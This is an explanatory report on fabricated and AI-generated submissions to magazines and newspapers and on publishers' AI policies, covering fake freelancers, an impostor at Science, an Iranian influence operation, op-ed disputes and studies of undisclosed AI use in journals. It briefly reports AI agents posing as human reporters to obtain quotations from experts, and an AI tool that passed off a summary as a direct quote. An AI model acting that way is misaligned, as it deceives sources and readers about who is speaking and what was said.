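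By then Hune-Brown had been writing to people quoted in articles Goldiee had published. Goldiee's piece in the design magazine Dwell quoted ten leading designers and architects, and several of them or their representatives denied having talked to her. Dwell, the Guardian, the nonprofit Outrider and the Journal of the Law Society of Scotland removed her work. The Scottish journal's editor, Joshua King, said the quotations hadn't seemed suspicious because they were what he would have expected those people to say. One person quoted in Dwell couldn't rule out having spoken to Goldiee and didn't mind the words attributed to her.

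King's explanation suggests why ordinary editing missed the problem. Language models are good at producing what a particular expert would probably say, so an editor who checks only whether a quotation sounds right is likely to approve a false one.

The pitches fit their targets for a similar reason, and a good fit no longer shows that the freelancer has read the magazine. Hune-Brown suspects that a model reworked his own call for stories into a pitch. In City AM's *Mass hallucinations*, an editor at the London newspaper describes giving ChatGPT a few recent issues of its magazine and getting two ideas worryingly close to stories he was already considering.

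Dwell's rates start at 50 cents a word, which is low for an article that takes ten interviews but good for one written without any. Fabrication also hurts honest beginners. After weeks on the case, Hune-Brown went back to his other pitches. He thought they probably included some from promising young writers, but he couldn't bear to look for them.

### An impostor with a real writer's clips

*Fake Caroline*, an October 2026 Columbia Journalism Review article by Tom Zeller Jr., who runs the science magazine Undark, describes how an impostor got a story into Science. In June, Science published a story about how heartbeats affect the brain under the name of Caroline Williams, an established British freelancer who hadn't written it. Someone had taken her name and her clips (published articles that a writer offers as samples), so searching for the freelancer's past work would not have exposed the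 impostor. Science removed the story three months later.

The story was accurate, and the impostor had really corresponded with the people it quoted, so checking the facts or contacting the sources would have revealed nothing wrong. But the sources and Science's editors had dealt with this person only by email. Science learned of the impersonation because editors at several other magazines had received pitches from the same impostor and told the real Williams, who posted a warning on LinkedIn that a Science editor saw in mid-September. Science then ran the pitch and first draft through Pangram, and the results showed heavy use of AI.

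An article under a false name did harm even though it was accurate. Williams wondered how many editors now had her on a mental list of people to avoid. Brendan Maher, the features editor at Nature, told Zeller that he now has to mistrust anyone new who approaches him.

Undark had also turned down the impostor's pitch, but only because the idea didn't suit it. Its editors caught another sender, who had proposed an elaborate article about a US army recruitment scheme during the Vietnam War. They could find no publishing record for her, and she avoided a video meeting. When she finally agreed to a voice call, she didn't know the material in her pitch. She had nevertheless placed articles elsewhere. For the past year, Undark has required people who pitch to tick a box confirming that they have read its AI policy, but Zeller writes that "it hasn't mattered."

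### Political articles under false names

Some people who submit AI-generated articles want influence rather than a fee. Antiwar.com, an American site that publishes opinion from across the political spectrum, began receiving AI-generated articles under false identities in spring 2026 and published some of them. *Antiwar.com's Fight To Keep the Scourge of AI-Generated Articles Off Our Site* (Anzalone, 2026) describes how the site's staff traced the articles.

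AI detectors flagged too many well-written articles to be useful on their own, so the staff began telephoning flagged authors, some of whom refused to talk. In July, a submission under one author's name arrived from another author's email address. The staff then gave ChatGPT a year of opinion articles and their original Word files. It picked out two groups of suspicious authors, and the files from three authors in the second group had strikingly similar metadata.

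The mixed-up email address and the metadata are evidence that one sender was behind several names. On its own, ChatGPT's opinion about style would not have proved much. In November, OpenAI's investigators wrote to the site about a covert Iranian operation that used AI to pitch English-language opinion pieces. The pair in the first group were two of its supposed authors. OpenAI thought the second group looked like a different operation using a similar approach. Ben Nimmo, who leads these investigations, said the Iranian operators were trying to "hijack real publications" because posting on social media hadn't reached enough people.

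### AI agents that apply for work openly

When the newsletter The Media Copilot advertised for freelance writers in 2026, at least four applicants openly identified themselves as AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. Its editor describes them in *The bots can write. Nobody will talk* (Pachal, 2026). His newsroom already publishes AI-drafted articles that people edit, so he had no objection in principle and asked an agent called Ash for a 500-word guide to a piece of office software. The draft arrived within a day. He thought it was potentially publishable after a full fact-check and some editing, but he didn't see why he should pay for something he could easily build himself.

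Another agent, Winnie, offered to conduct interviews. It sent 113 emails to 63 organizations and got one reply, from Pachal, and no interviews. Winnie probably failed more because people were unwilling to talk to an agent than because of what agents can do. Pachal cites an investigation that found agents posing as human reporters for the site The Wire by Acutus and collecting quotations from real experts. He also cites 13 experiments in which people consistently trusted others less after learning that they had used AI. If that holds here, an agent's operator has a reason to hide that it is an agent, and a freelancer has a reason to hide using a chatbot.

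### What each check tests

The checks that caught these people were mostly ordinary reporting, done before or after publication. Each check tests for something different, and each can be evaded.

| Check | What it tests | What can get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Search for clips and ask the editors who published them | Whether the past work exists | A stolen name with real clips, as at Science |
| Contact the named writer at an address found independently | Whether the sender is that writer | An invented writer with an invented website |
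| Phone or video call about the pitch | Whether a person is there who knows the subject | A well-prepared caller |
| Email to the people quoted | Whether the interviews happened | An impostor who really did the interviews |
| Reporting notes or recordings | How the writer gathered the material | Notes that a chatbot invented |
| Payment details | Whether the name belongs to a real payee | A fraudster with a matching account |
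| Detector | Whether a model shaped the wording | Blanchard's story, which two detectors passed |
| File metadata | Whether supposedly separate authors share a source | Text pasted into a new file |

When a pitch quotes a named source, contacting that person is probably the most useful check for the effort it takes. Hune-Brown's one email about Martin would have been enough to justify cancelling the commission. The check is also hard to fake, because the editor chooses whom to ask and that person has nothing to gain. It doesn't work for personal essays like Goldiee's Guardian piece about discovering underground music in England, which quoted nobody.

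Calls would have stopped the impostor at Science, if only because she might have refused one. But they disadvantage deaf writers and people with good reasons to stay anonymous. They may also become less reliable, since AI agents can already hold interviews by voice or with an animated face. Editors will learn more by asking about details that aren't in the pitch than by only confirming that somebody answers the phone.

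### The New Atlantis puts the burden of proof on writers

The New Atlantis, an American journal of technology and society, takes finished articles and pitches from strangers by email. In late 2026 it adopted an unusually strict policy that bans AI-generated and AI-edited text, including grammar fixes, as reported in Entangled Text's *The New Atlantis bans all AI-written text* (2026). The journal will presume that anything that reads like AI is AI unless the writer proves otherwise. According to the consultant Neely's *Human authorship is becoming a premium product* (2026), the editors say they owe writers no explanation for their doubts.

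Before ChatGPT, the journal typically received fewer than ten unsolicited submissions a month. In July 2026 it received 83, and detection tools found signs of AI use in a growing share of submissions. The editors also discovered that a few pieces they had published began partly as AI drafts. They argue that readers of an essay must be able to hear someone speaking. Neely also sees a commercial reason for this, since competent prose is now free but readers will still value knowing that a particular person stands behind it.

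At July's rate of 83 essays a month, the journal would receive about 1,000 submissions a year, fewer than Clarkesworld receives in a month. Reading 83 essays at 20 minutes each takes about 28 hours, which is a lot for a small staff but possible. The editors must still read an essay to notice that it sounds like AI, so the presumption saves only the work that follows, such as asking for drafts, arranging a call and arguing with the writer about the result. Most submissions would not need that work, because editors have always been free to reject an essay without giving a reason. The presumption therefore matters mainly for essays that the editors would like to print but don't trust.

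### Whom the presumption may wrong

Suppose ten submissions a month are still written without AI, and the editors mistake one in 20 of these for AI writing. The rule would wrong six writers a year. If the journal would have printed one in twelve of their essays, it loses one good essay every two years, which is a small loss for one journal. If fifty magazines adopted the same presumption, though, it would fall on the same people each time, because they would submit work in the same style. Without explanations, they might never learn why nobody prints their work.

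Some writers have already changed their style to avoid suspicion. *The Gatekeepers Got New Keys This Week* (Avis, 2026) recounts NPR's report on Sally McGraw, a nonfiction writer with more than twenty years' experience. Several AI detectors flagged a sample of her writing, and she believes she lost a job because of this, though the client said it wasn't the deciding factor. She now avoids certain words and sometimes leaves out commas she would normally use.

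The writer may also have no way to meet the burden of proof. *Articles of Faith* (Avis, 2026) describes a romance novelist who produced eleven drafts, character notes and plotting plans after a British publisher ran her manuscript through Pangram. Her agent dropped her anyway, and Jane Friedman, who wrote about the case, doubts that drafts could ever have cleared her. Proving that no software ever corrected a comma is harder still. But an editor can question an essayist about the argument, so The New Atlantis would be fairer to writers if it promised to talk with anyone whose essay it wanted to print but doubted.

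The best defense of the journal starts from its own reason for the ban, that readers should hear a person speaking. On that view, editors can reject prose that sounds like a chatbot as a matter of taste, whoever wrote it. They can't be factually wrong about whether they like an essay's voice, but presuming that the writer used AI is a factual claim that may be false. A journal could keep nearly all of the benefit by announcing that it doesn't publish prose that sounds like AI, without accusing the writer of using it.

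Reading for voice would not enforce the whole ban, either. The editors evidently didn't notice the AI's writing in the partly AI-drafted pieces they chose to publish. They are even less likely to notice grammar corrected by AI, so that part of the ban will mostly affect writers who follow it voluntarily.

### Where other magazines draw the line

Most magazines with AI policies don't state who bears the burden of proof, and they differ over which uses they accept. Undark's *Artificial Intelligence Policy* applies to pitches as well as articles. Christianity Today (2026) extends its ban to planning. Issues in Science and Technology's *AI Policy* bans AI-written copy and requires disclosure of all other AI use, while The Yale Review's *Policy on Generative Artificial Intelligence* allows some AI-generated language. Editors Mills and Russo (2026) explain their magazine's rule in *The American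 Conservative's AI Writing Policy*.

| Magazine | May AI write sentences? | May AI correct the writer's sentences? | May AI help with ideas or research? | Stated consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undark | No | No line-editing | Yes, for brainstorming and research | No further invitations if AI substantially produced the work |
| Christianity Today | No | No, though ordinary spell-check is fine | Search and transcription only | Editors can cancel the commission |
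| The American Conservative | No | Unclear | Yes, for research | Editors won't publish the piece |
| Issues in Science and Technology | No | Only with disclosure | Only with disclosure | None |
| The Yale Review | Yes, with disclosure, but not a whole draft | Unclear | Yes, but AI may not supply the whole argument | None |
| Antiwar.com | No | Unclear | Unclear | Rejection, or a call before publication |

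If a biologist wrote an essay alone in her second language and corrected it with Grammarly, The New Atlantis and Christianity Today would both refuse it, although Christianity Today tells writers that its own copy editors will make those corrections. Issues in Science and Technology would expect her to disclose the software. The Yale Review asks for a note only when AI-generated language is meaningful or visible, so she probably wouldn't have to mention it. It's hard to predict whether Undark would accept the essay, because it forbids AI line-editing but allows "light copy-editing" in a sentence that may apply only to its staff. A magazine that bans grammar software either corrects the English itself or favors people who already write polished English.

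The consequences for writers mostly depend on what editors believe. Christianity Today can cancel a commission if it believes a writer broke its AI rule, but it admits that detectors are fallible and promises to assume the best of its writers. The American Conservative checks every submission with both detection tools and its editors' judgment. Publications sometimes act against real, named contributors. The Australian site Crikey took down a series of articles because the writer had used ChatGPT in editing them, according to Press Gazette.

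Mills and Russo give the fullest argument for banning AI prose. They say readers can trust journalism only if someone is responsible for all of it, and that a journalist can take responsibility only by writing the entire article, including the dull background paragraphs, because checking those sometimes overturns the story. But people routinely take responsibility for words they didn't write. A politician is responsible for a speechwriter's sentences, and an author could check each line of a chatbot's draft. Mills and Russo's argument about habits is stronger, because someone who has to compose a paragraph is more likely to notice a missing fact than someone who skims a finished one. That is a claim about how people usually behave, though, and it could be tested.

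An essayist in The American Spectator (*Would the Whiff of AI Have Panicked Harold Ross?*) asks whether such rules mean that editors no longer trust their own judgment to uphold standards. That may be a fair criticism of rules meant to protect prose quality, but it doesn't apply to the false freelancers, because nobody can tell from a good article whether its author is using a stolen name. Most of the policies in the table don't address false freelancers either. They regulate how a text was written, and of the six magazines only Antiwar.com describes checking who its authors are.

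## Opinion pages: The Wall Street Journal and The New York Times set opposite rules

Newspaper opinion pages also publish outsiders, but many of these contributors are so well known that nobody doubts who they are. The dispute is over whether they wrote the text themselves. In August 2026 The Wall Street Journal defended an op-ed (an opinion article by an outside contributor) that its author had written with AI. Three months earlier, The New York Times had reminded its freelancers that they may not even have a chatbot rephrase their work.

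### Druckenmiller on the bond market

On August 24 the Journal published "Let the Bond Market Speak" by the billionaire investor Stanley Druckenmiller. He criticized Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent for intervening in the market to hold down interest rates on government bonds. The rebuke was news because the two had worked together under the financier George Soros. Readers soon noticed lines such as "that isn't a crisis. It is an invoice", and the economist Claudia Sahm posted a result from the AI detector Pangram that rated the piece 100% AI.

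"Of course I used AI," Druckenmiller said the next day, according to NOTUS's *Billionaire Stanley Druckenmiller's WSJ Op-Ed Criticizing Bessent Was Written With AI*. He said he now writes everything with it, "for the same reason I use a calculator when I do math problems", but denied that it had written "the whole thing" and said he had rejected many of its suggestions. The Pangram score is consistent with his account, because a text can score 100% even when a person wrote part of every passage.

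Many of his intended readers didn't mind. Axios' *Stanley Druckenmiller makes AI writing a billionaire flex* reports that the financial world paid more attention to his criticism than to his style. Sahm called his use of AI "the sickest burn of 2026" because he hadn't wasted his own time explaining why Bessent was wrong.

### Gigot's test

Paul Gigot, who edits the Journal's editorial page, said that what matters is whether a piece reflects "an author's original argument" and whether the author has the standing and credibility to make it. He said the paper had known Druckenmiller for years and nobody could doubt that the opinion was his. The Journal said that Druckenmiller had broken none of its policies (Nover, 2026, *Wall Street Journal defends billionaire's use of AI to write op-ed*), and it didn't add an editor's note.

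Gigot forbids his own staff to let AI draft anything, because readers need to know that "we're not subcontracting our ideas or prose", he writes in a follow-up column quoted in *Much ado about artificial intelligence* (Roush, 2026). He argues that outside contributors are different because they aren't professional writers and readers want their expertise. People read Druckenmiller for what he knows about markets, for example, while they read the Journal columnist Holman Jenkins partly for his idiosyncratic style.

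This position is coherent, since what a newspaper owes its readers may well depend on why they are reading. But readers can only make that distinction if they know which articles AI helped to write. According to a summary in the Greek newspaper To Vima, Gigot doubts that a disclosure rule would work and asks whether editors would have to interrogate every contributor about exactly how they used a chatbot. A full account of each author's chatbot use would be hard to get, but editors could easily have added a one-line note to this op-ed, because Druckenmiller had already told a reporter about using AI.

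Editors also need to question only the writers they plan to publish. The Journal, the Times and The Washington Post printed a combined 310 guest columns in a month, according to *AI writing has already begun to appear on the opinion pages* (Albergotti, 2026). A twenty-minute call to each writer would have taken each paper about 34 hours on average, which is substantial but manageable for a large newspaper.

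The calls would matter more for strangers than for Druckenmiller, whose views on markets editors already knew. If an unknown teacher sends an AI-drafted op-ed about school closures, the editor can't tell from the text whether she held that opinion before a chatbot wrote it up. The editor can phone her or, more quickly, reject the piece because she lacks standing. An editor short of time will be tempted to use Gigot's test mainly to check whether the author is already prominent.

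It is also hard to say when an argument is the author's own. Druckenmiller rejected many of the AI's suggestions, so he presumably accepted others. If one he accepted was a new reason to oppose Bessent's policy, the AI supplied part of the argument, even though Druckenmiller agreed with it and put his name to it.

*The WSJ Crosses the A.I. Rubicon* (LoGiurato, 2026) reported that the paper's union and some of the Journal's newsroom staff raised concerns about the precedent. The newsroom is separate from Gigot's department and has a different AI policy, but its reporters share the paper's name, so they have a stake in what readers conclude. Gigot dismissed his critics as "media hall monitors".

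Columbia Journalism Review's *Slippery Slop* blames the editors more than Druckenmiller, who could assume that someone would have objected if AI were a problem. It also rejects his comparison with a calculator, because a calculator can't decide what assumptions a financial model should make. The comparison is also weak because a sum has only one correct answer, whereas there are many good ways to argue against a bond policy, and readers learn something about an author's judgment from the choices the author makes among them.

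### A book review with another critic's paragraphs

In January 2026 the Times published freelancer Alex Preston's review of Jean-Baptiste Andrea's novel *Watching Over Her*. In late March a reader pointed out that it resembled Christobel Kent's August 2025 review in the Guardian. Preston's review took phrases and full paragraphs from Kent's, according to *A New York Times critic used AI to write his review*.

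Preston admitted to the Times that he had used an AI tool to help draft the piece. He told TheWrap (*New York Times Cuts Ties With Book Review Writer Over AI Use*) that he had "improperly" used an AI editing tool on his own draft and had failed to notice the overlap. The Times added a note linking to the Guardian review and stopped working with him. He had written six reviews for the paper since 2021 and said he had not used AI on the others.

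Newspapers punished copied paragraphs long before chatbots, so the Times needed no AI rule to act. An AI detector might have shown that a model had shaped Preston's wording, but not that the wording was Kent's. Software that compares submissions with published articles would have been a better check. Instead, the Times relied on a reader who happened to know both reviews and noticed the overlap almost three months after publication.

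The Times's union used the case in its contract talks. On April 7 its leaders called the paper's AI standards "woefully inadequate," Axios reported in *NYT union tells management its AI standards are "woefully inadequate"* (2026). They complained that the guidelines were often open to interpretation and left the burden on writers and editors instead of company leaders, according to TheWrap's *New York Times Guild Slams Paper's AI Policies as 'Woefully Inadequate'*.

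### Four chatbots as first readers

The dispute over "Modern Love", the Times's column of personal essays, was about much lighter AI use. In October 2025 the column published Kate Gilgan's essay about losing custody of her son when she was drinking heavily. In March 2026 another writer, Becky Tuch, accused Gilgan of using AI, with no evidence except the essay's style.

Gilgan then acknowledged using ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot and Perplexity to plan and edit the essay, though she denied pasting in any of their text. She explained her method to Harrison Dupré in *We Talked to a Writer Accused of Publishing An AI-Generated Essay*. She asked a chatbot to collect everything on the internet that might help her get into the column. She rearranged the essay after getting chatbot advice that she needed a tight story arc. She also asked whether passages sounded histrionic or blamed her ex-husband for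 everything. She compared the chatbots to a human editor, who may rephrase a sentence or two but won't come up with a new one.

By Gilgan's account, the essay is AI-edited at most, and perhaps not even that if she did all the rewriting herself. Tuch was right to suspect that AI had influenced it, but it would be wrong to conclude that a chatbot wrote it.

### The rule of May 2026

On May 12 the Times emailed its freelancers what it called a periodic reminder of its AI policy. Harrison Dupré's *New York Times Issues Stern Warning to Its Freelance Writers About AI* quotes the accompanying document, which bans using generative AI "to create, draft, guide, clean up, edit, improve, or rephrase your writing". Freelancers may use it only for "high-level" brainstorming. The email also bars them from submitting any material "that has been input into these tools". Pugliese published the memo, which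 came from the standards editor, Susan Wessling, and told freelancers with doubts to ask their editor first.

The clause about input goes further than most magazines' rules. A freelancer who asks Claude to look for factual errors in a finished draft breaks it even if she doesn't change a word. Gilgan's questions about tone would break it too, and the word "guide" probably covers the advice she got about her story arc. The policy lists chatbots, AI search products and image generators, so ordinary spell-check is probably fine. The policy is less clear on whether a freelancer may accept a suggestion from a grammar checker that runs on a language model.

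The Journal forbids its staff columnists to draft with AI but lets outsiders do it, while the Times forbids freelancers nearly every use and gives its own journalists separate guidelines and a set of approved AI tools. The Times may treat the two groups differently partly because it can train its staff and choose their software, but can't watch a freelancer work. Training doesn't prevent every error, though. Shortly before the reminder, the Times corrected an article by its Canada bureau chief that quoted the Conservative leader Pierre Poilievre as saying something he never said. An AI tool had summarized his views and presented the summary as a quotation.

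### Jonathan Alpert's denial

On November 25 the Times published an essay by the psychotherapist Jonathan Alpert arguing against cutting off relatives over politics. Readers posted Pangram results showing that over 70% of it was probably AI-generated, and Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Did the New York Times Just Accidentally Publish an AI-Generated Article?*, got the same result. Several of Alpert's other 2026 articles scored over 90%, and a few scored 100%. An essay he wrote for the Times in 2012 scored as entirely human.

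Alpert says he wrote the essay himself, knew the Times's policy and went through several rounds of revisions with its editors. He has occasionally accepted automatic spelling and grammar suggestions. He says his writing has changed since 2012 and that he can't explain the difference in scores. He suspects that some of the criticism is politically motivated, which may be true but doesn't affect Pangram's results.

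The comparison with 2012 is evidence against Alpert, but a writer's style can change a lot in 14 years. Articles from 2021 or 2022, just before ChatGPT, would be a better comparison. If its editors kept the version he first submitted, the Times could also scan it and compare it with the later ones. Spelling and grammar corrections alone shouldn't produce a score of 70%. The Times didn't respond to a request for comment.

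Alpert asked whether writers must now spend extra time documenting their work in case they have to defend it. For now, that would be wise, though it takes almost no extra work in a program that saves every version.

He has also written for the Journal this year. His Pangram score would hardly matter there under Gigot's test, because he is a practicing therapist and nobody disputes that he holds these views.

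### What other newspapers told Nieman Lab

After Gigot's defense, Joshua Benton of Nieman Lab, which covers the news industry, asked opinion editors at 24 prominent American newspapers whether they would follow the Journal. None of those who replied would, according to *Newspaper opinion editors push back on AI-written op-eds after WSJ defense* (Abu-Fadel, 2026). An AI wrote the first draft of that article, according to a note at the end. Editors who quietly accept AI-drafted op-eds had less reason to answer Benton, so newspapers may be less united than the replies suggest.

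The table compares five of the papers that answered Benton with the Journal, the Times, The Washington Post and the Financial Times.

| Newspaper | May AI write an outsider's op-ed? | May AI edit it? | What editors do about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Wall Street Journal | Yes, if the argument is the author's | Yes | Judge the author's standing and reject low-effort work |
| The New York Times | No | No | Remind freelancers of the rule; cut ties with Preston |
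| The Washington Post | No | No | Have authors confirm that they used no AI |
| Financial Times | No | No | Added a note to one column |
| Los Angeles Times | No, though research with AI is fine | Unclear | Unclear |
| USA Today | No | Only basic spelling and grammar checks | Unclear |
| Chicago Tribune | No | Probably not | Unclear |
| The Denver Post | No | Unclear | Screen submissions with Grammarly's detector |
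| The Oregonian | No | Its editor finds a ban hard to justify | Have tested detectors, with little confidence in them |

Chris Jones of the Chicago Tribune said his page wants "human opinions, crafted and honed by humans". Megan Schrader of The Denver Post is certain that her page has unknowingly published AI-written material despite its screening. When the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette still had an opinion section, its two editors relied on "gut". Brandon McGinley, the former editorial page editor, said they might do something different now because AI writing has become more common and harder to spot.

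Requiring writers to promise that they didn't use AI doesn't always work. The Post requires guest writers to confirm that their work was "not created or manipulated with artificial intelligence or editing software". In August it published a column by Santiago Schnell, the provost of Dartmouth, that Pangram scored as 100% AI. According to Albergotti, Schnell said that he wrote it from his own thinking, then used ChatGPT to refine a few arguments and check the grammar. If so, he broke the rule without seeing anything wrong with what he did. He also pointed out that detectors may be biased against non-native English speakers like him. His use of ChatGPT could explain a high score without any bias, although refining "a few arguments" suggests lighter editing than a score of 100% usually indicates.

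After readers questioned a column on tariffs by the Harvard economist Ricardo Hausmann, the Financial Times added a note saying that AI had condensed a longer draft before he submitted it, and that the paper's code forbids AI in the writing process. Druckenmiller's readers, by contrast, had to learn about heavier AI use from another publication.

Enforcement that relies on contributors admitting they used AI gives them a reason to deny it. The Times dropped Preston after he admitted using AI. It didn't comment on Alpert, who denied using it. It also didn't comment on an August guest essay by Jen Easterly, a former cybersecurity official, that Pangram had flagged. Easterly didn't respond to questions about the essay. Gigot suggests that Druckenmiller's real offense was admitting he used AI.

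Software companies may give editors other evidence of AI use. In August, Anthropic announced that Claude would embed an invisible watermark in the text it generates (Dhawan, 2026, *AI writing is A-ok if you're a billionaire*). Some people objected that the mark would cast suspicion on writers who use Claude only to edit or proofread. That would matter less at a newspaper that bans AI for both drafting and editing than at one that allows it for a final polish.

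Student newspapers face the same questions. On November 6, the Columbia Daily Spectator's *Reintroducing our editing process in the age of AI* (2026) explained to prospective contributors what happens to an op-ed after they submit it.

### How is a chatbot different from a speechwriter?

Gigot asks how a politician who hires a speechwriter or "a Beltway writing shop" differs from an investor who uses AI to streamline an essay. Junior staff and public relations firms have long written op-eds for prominent people without disclosure, as Semafor reported in *The AI writing taboo begins to fade following WSJ op-ed* (2026). The byline on such a piece only means that the named person approves of the text, as Druckenmiller did of his. If a byline means no more than that, editors who accept ghostwriters have no obvious reason to refuse chatbots.

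In *AI commentaries are an abomination*, Kennedy accepts the comparison but draws the opposite conclusion, that newspapers should disclose both. He expects disclosure to weaken an executive's argument, and thinks it should if the executive couldn't be bothered to write it. Richard Tofel, whom he quotes, thinks readers roughly understand how officials' op-eds are written, so they have less need to be told. But Tofel says editors must know "who or what has done the writing" and make sure that the person who signs stands behind every word. His assumption about readers is plausible for a president but less so for a university provost or a therapist, whom most readers would expect to write their own essays.

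One reply to Gigot is that a speechwriter provides more accountability than a chatbot. A speechwriter is a second person who can notice that a claim is false, ask the boss what she really thinks, or refuse to write something, and who, unlike a chatbot, may lose a job over a serious mistake. But the person who signs is responsible in either case, and a careful chatbot user might check facts better than an overworked press aide. The reply is therefore strongest when nobody reads the draft closely, as seems to have happened with Preston, and it will weaken as models make fewer errors.

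Kennedy asks why Joe Biden could use his paid speechwriters' words in his 1988 presidential campaign, but was driven out of the race for using those of the British politician Neil Kinnock. The difference is probably consent, since speechwriters agree to let a candidate use their words and Kinnock had not. Kent hadn't agreed to write Preston's review either. A ghostwriter can also plagiarize, but usually knows it, while someone using a chatbot may copy another writer without realizing it.

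Ghostwriting was also expensive, which limited how much of it editors received. Suppose a lobbying firm wants 50 local business owners to sign op-eds against a new tax. If a ghostwriter charges $100 an hour and spends ten hours on each op-ed, the campaign costs $50,000. If a chatbot drafts the op-eds and the ghostwriter spends half an hour checking each one, it costs $2,500. The owners might all sincerely agree with what they signed, but editors would have much more to read, and the public might mistake one firm's campaign for spontaneous opposition. A newspaper that printed occasional ghostwritten columns could reasonably refuse op-eds produced this way.

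The media historian Michael Socolow told Columbia Journalism Review he fears that AI makes the Journal's opinion section "fungible", an industrial product that needs no human involvement. Ghostwriters at least differ from one another, whereas thousands of contributors now use the same few chatbots. But ghostwritten op-eds weren't very original either. Semafor calls them watered down and argues that AI just replaces one form of slop with another. In *On The Wall Street Journal's A.I.-Written Op-ed*, Spiers jokes that she, as a professional op-ed writer, has less real competition when others use AI.

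The best argument for allowing chatbots is fairness, because a nurse who wants to write about staffing in her hospital doesn't have a senator's press office. Helen Jung, who edits opinion at The Oregonian, told Benton that it would be hard to forbid ordinary contributors to polish their writing with AI while newspapers print op-eds that communications staff wrote for officials. She would still refuse a piece if AI had generated the argument or the draft, so the nurse would get less help than the senator, whose staff may write the whole piece.

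Gigot's rule would let the nurse use the same help as Druckenmiller, but only if editors thought she had the standing to be published. Dhawan objects that the public excuses a billionaire for AI use that can end other people's careers. She proposes that every published piece carry a note on where its ideas came from and what AI did. Such a note would do Druckenmiller little harm, because his readers want his opinion anyway, but it might keep an unknown nurse from being published unless editors promised not to hold a modest use of AI against her.

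A ban on chatbots that tolerates ghostwriters is also becoming hard to apply, because ghostwriters can use chatbots too. The news site New York Focus scanned 43 recent op-eds by New York politicians with Pangram, which flagged at least some text in most of them as AI-generated. A politician who signed an aide's draft could truthfully tell an editor that she hadn't used AI, even if the aide had, just as Ballard says she didn't know what her freelance editor had done. Editors who want to know who or what wrote an op-ed would have to ask about everyone who worked on it.

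## Academic journals: disclosure rules that authors rarely follow

Academic journals mostly let authors write with AI as long as they disclose it, but very few disclose it. In *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (2025), He and Bu searched the full text of 75,172 papers from 2023 onward and found 76 that disclosed using AI for writing, about one in a thousand.

### What journals ask for

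In January 2025, Yongyuan He and Yi Bu of Peking University collected the author guidelines of 5,114 journals in the top quarter of their fields by citation impact. Two language models classified the guidelines, and the researchers settled the cases where the classifications differed.

| Rule for authors | Journals | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AI allowed, disclosure required | 3,556 | 69.5% |
| No AI policy found | 1,529 | 29.9% |
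| AI prohibited | 27 | 0.5% |
| AI allowed without disclosure | 2 | 0.04% |

When they collected the guidelines again in October 2025, nearly 800 more journals required disclosure. Most of these had previously had no policy.

Journals with AI rules generally agree that AI can't be an author and that people are responsible for the text, but they ask authors to disclose different details. The medical journal JAMA asks authors to name the model and supply the prompt, and it restricts AI use in letters and opinion pieces, according to a JAMA editor on the panel in *Generative AI in Publishing*. The American Statistical Association asks which part of the submission AI affected. The Annals of Statistics had no AI rule at the time of the panel.

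Journals also disagree about where the disclosure belongs. *Variability in Journal and Publisher Policies on Artificial Intelligence Use* examined 29 orthopedic and biomedical journals that had policies. Eleven wanted the statement in the methods section and four in a section of its own. Others wanted it in the cover letter or in several places, or didn't specify. An author who sends a rejected paper to a second journal may have to move or rewrite the disclosure.

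### Estimating AI use from adjectives

He and Bu estimated how much AI writing a large group of abstracts contained, rather than identifying individual AI-written papers. Their method, developed by Weixin Liang and colleagues, works because language models use some adjectives much more often than scientists did before 2023. For example, if "intricate" appears in 2% of human-written abstracts, 10% of AI-written ones and 4% of a group of journals' abstracts, then the AI share α satisfies 0.02(1 − α) + 0.10α = 0.04, so α is 25%. The real method finds the share that best fits the whole pattern of adjective use.

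They applied this to 5,235,012 abstracts from January 2021 to June 2025. The estimate rose sharply from 2023, at about the same rate in journals with and without AI policies. It grew faster in the physical sciences than in the social sciences, and faster among authors in non-English-speaking countries, but within each group journals with and without policies followed the same trend. Bu told Bradford, in *AI Policies Fail to Reduce Undisclosed AI Use*, that researchers were "voting with their keyboards".

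He and Bu got nearly the same curve when they instead counted 110 words typical of chatbots, or compared word frequencies with those of 2021 and 2022. The main weakness is that the method can't distinguish AI-drafted text from AI-edited text. If a journal allows language polishing but forbids a chatbot to write whole sections, its results would look the same whether or not its authors obeyed.

### 76 disclosures

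The disclosure rate rose from 0.01% in the first quarter of 2023 to 0.43% in the first quarter of 2025. The estimated share of AI writing in that later quarter was roughly 17%, about 40 times the disclosure rate.

Two thirds of the 76 disclosures came from journals with AI policies, but about 70% of the journals had such policies. If those journals also published about 70% of the papers in the sample, their authors were no more likely to disclose than authors in journals without policies.

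The count of disclosures is probably too low. He and Bu report disclosures in the methods and acknowledgments sections, but some journals ask for a separate statement just before the references, and the search may have missed some of these. It also couldn't include anything authors told editors in a cover letter or on a submission form. The sample leans toward open-access publishers, whose papers were easier to download. But only an enormous number of missed disclosures could close a gap of 40 to one.

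Wolfrath, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature*, found a similar gap at JAMA Network Open, which has a disclosure policy. They ran 7,251 of the journal's articles from January 2022 to March 2025 through the detector Originality.ai, which flagged 195 as containing more than 10% AI text. The monthly share of flagged articles rose from zero to about 11%. Only 15 articles disclosed AI writing, and six of those were flagged.

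Some of the flags are wrong. In the months before chatbots became popular, the detector flagged up to 2.2% of articles. If it wrongly flags 1% of human writing, about 70 of the 195 are errors. But even if 2.2 percentage points of the March 2025 figure are errors, about one article in eleven that month contained AI text. Originality.ai also misses a lot of AI text, as the Chicago tests showed. It missed nine of the 15 articles whose authors admitted using AI.

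Invited commentaries had the highest rate, 6.7%, compared with 2.2% for research articles. People presumably read commentaries for the expert's own opinion, so undisclosed AI drafting matters more in a commentary than in a description of laboratory methods.

### A study that found far more disclosure

In *Moving from disclosure to substance in AI transparency*, Zhan and Moore (2026) conclude nearly the opposite, that disclosure mandates "are working" and most researchers comply. They based this on a search of 10,000 preprints from 2024 and 2025 on bioRxiv, a server for biology papers.

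Their figures are hard to reconcile. They first report that the share of preprints disclosing any AI use rose from 54% to 58%, but a later breakdown of the same sample finds no detectable disclosure in 69.8% of papers. Another 2.3% mention AI in general terms, 25.8% name a tool without saying what it did, and 2.2% name a tool and give its purpose.

The 25.8% probably includes papers that didn't disclose AI-assisted writing, because the software looked for product names and could have picked up a paper that used ChatGPT to label data, or one that studied ChatGPT. He and Bu removed such cases in a second step. Zhan and Moore acknowledge that they didn't check the most detailed category against human readers. The odds of sharing computer code were about 1.8 times as high for papers in that category as for others, which suggests that many of them disclosed help with programming.

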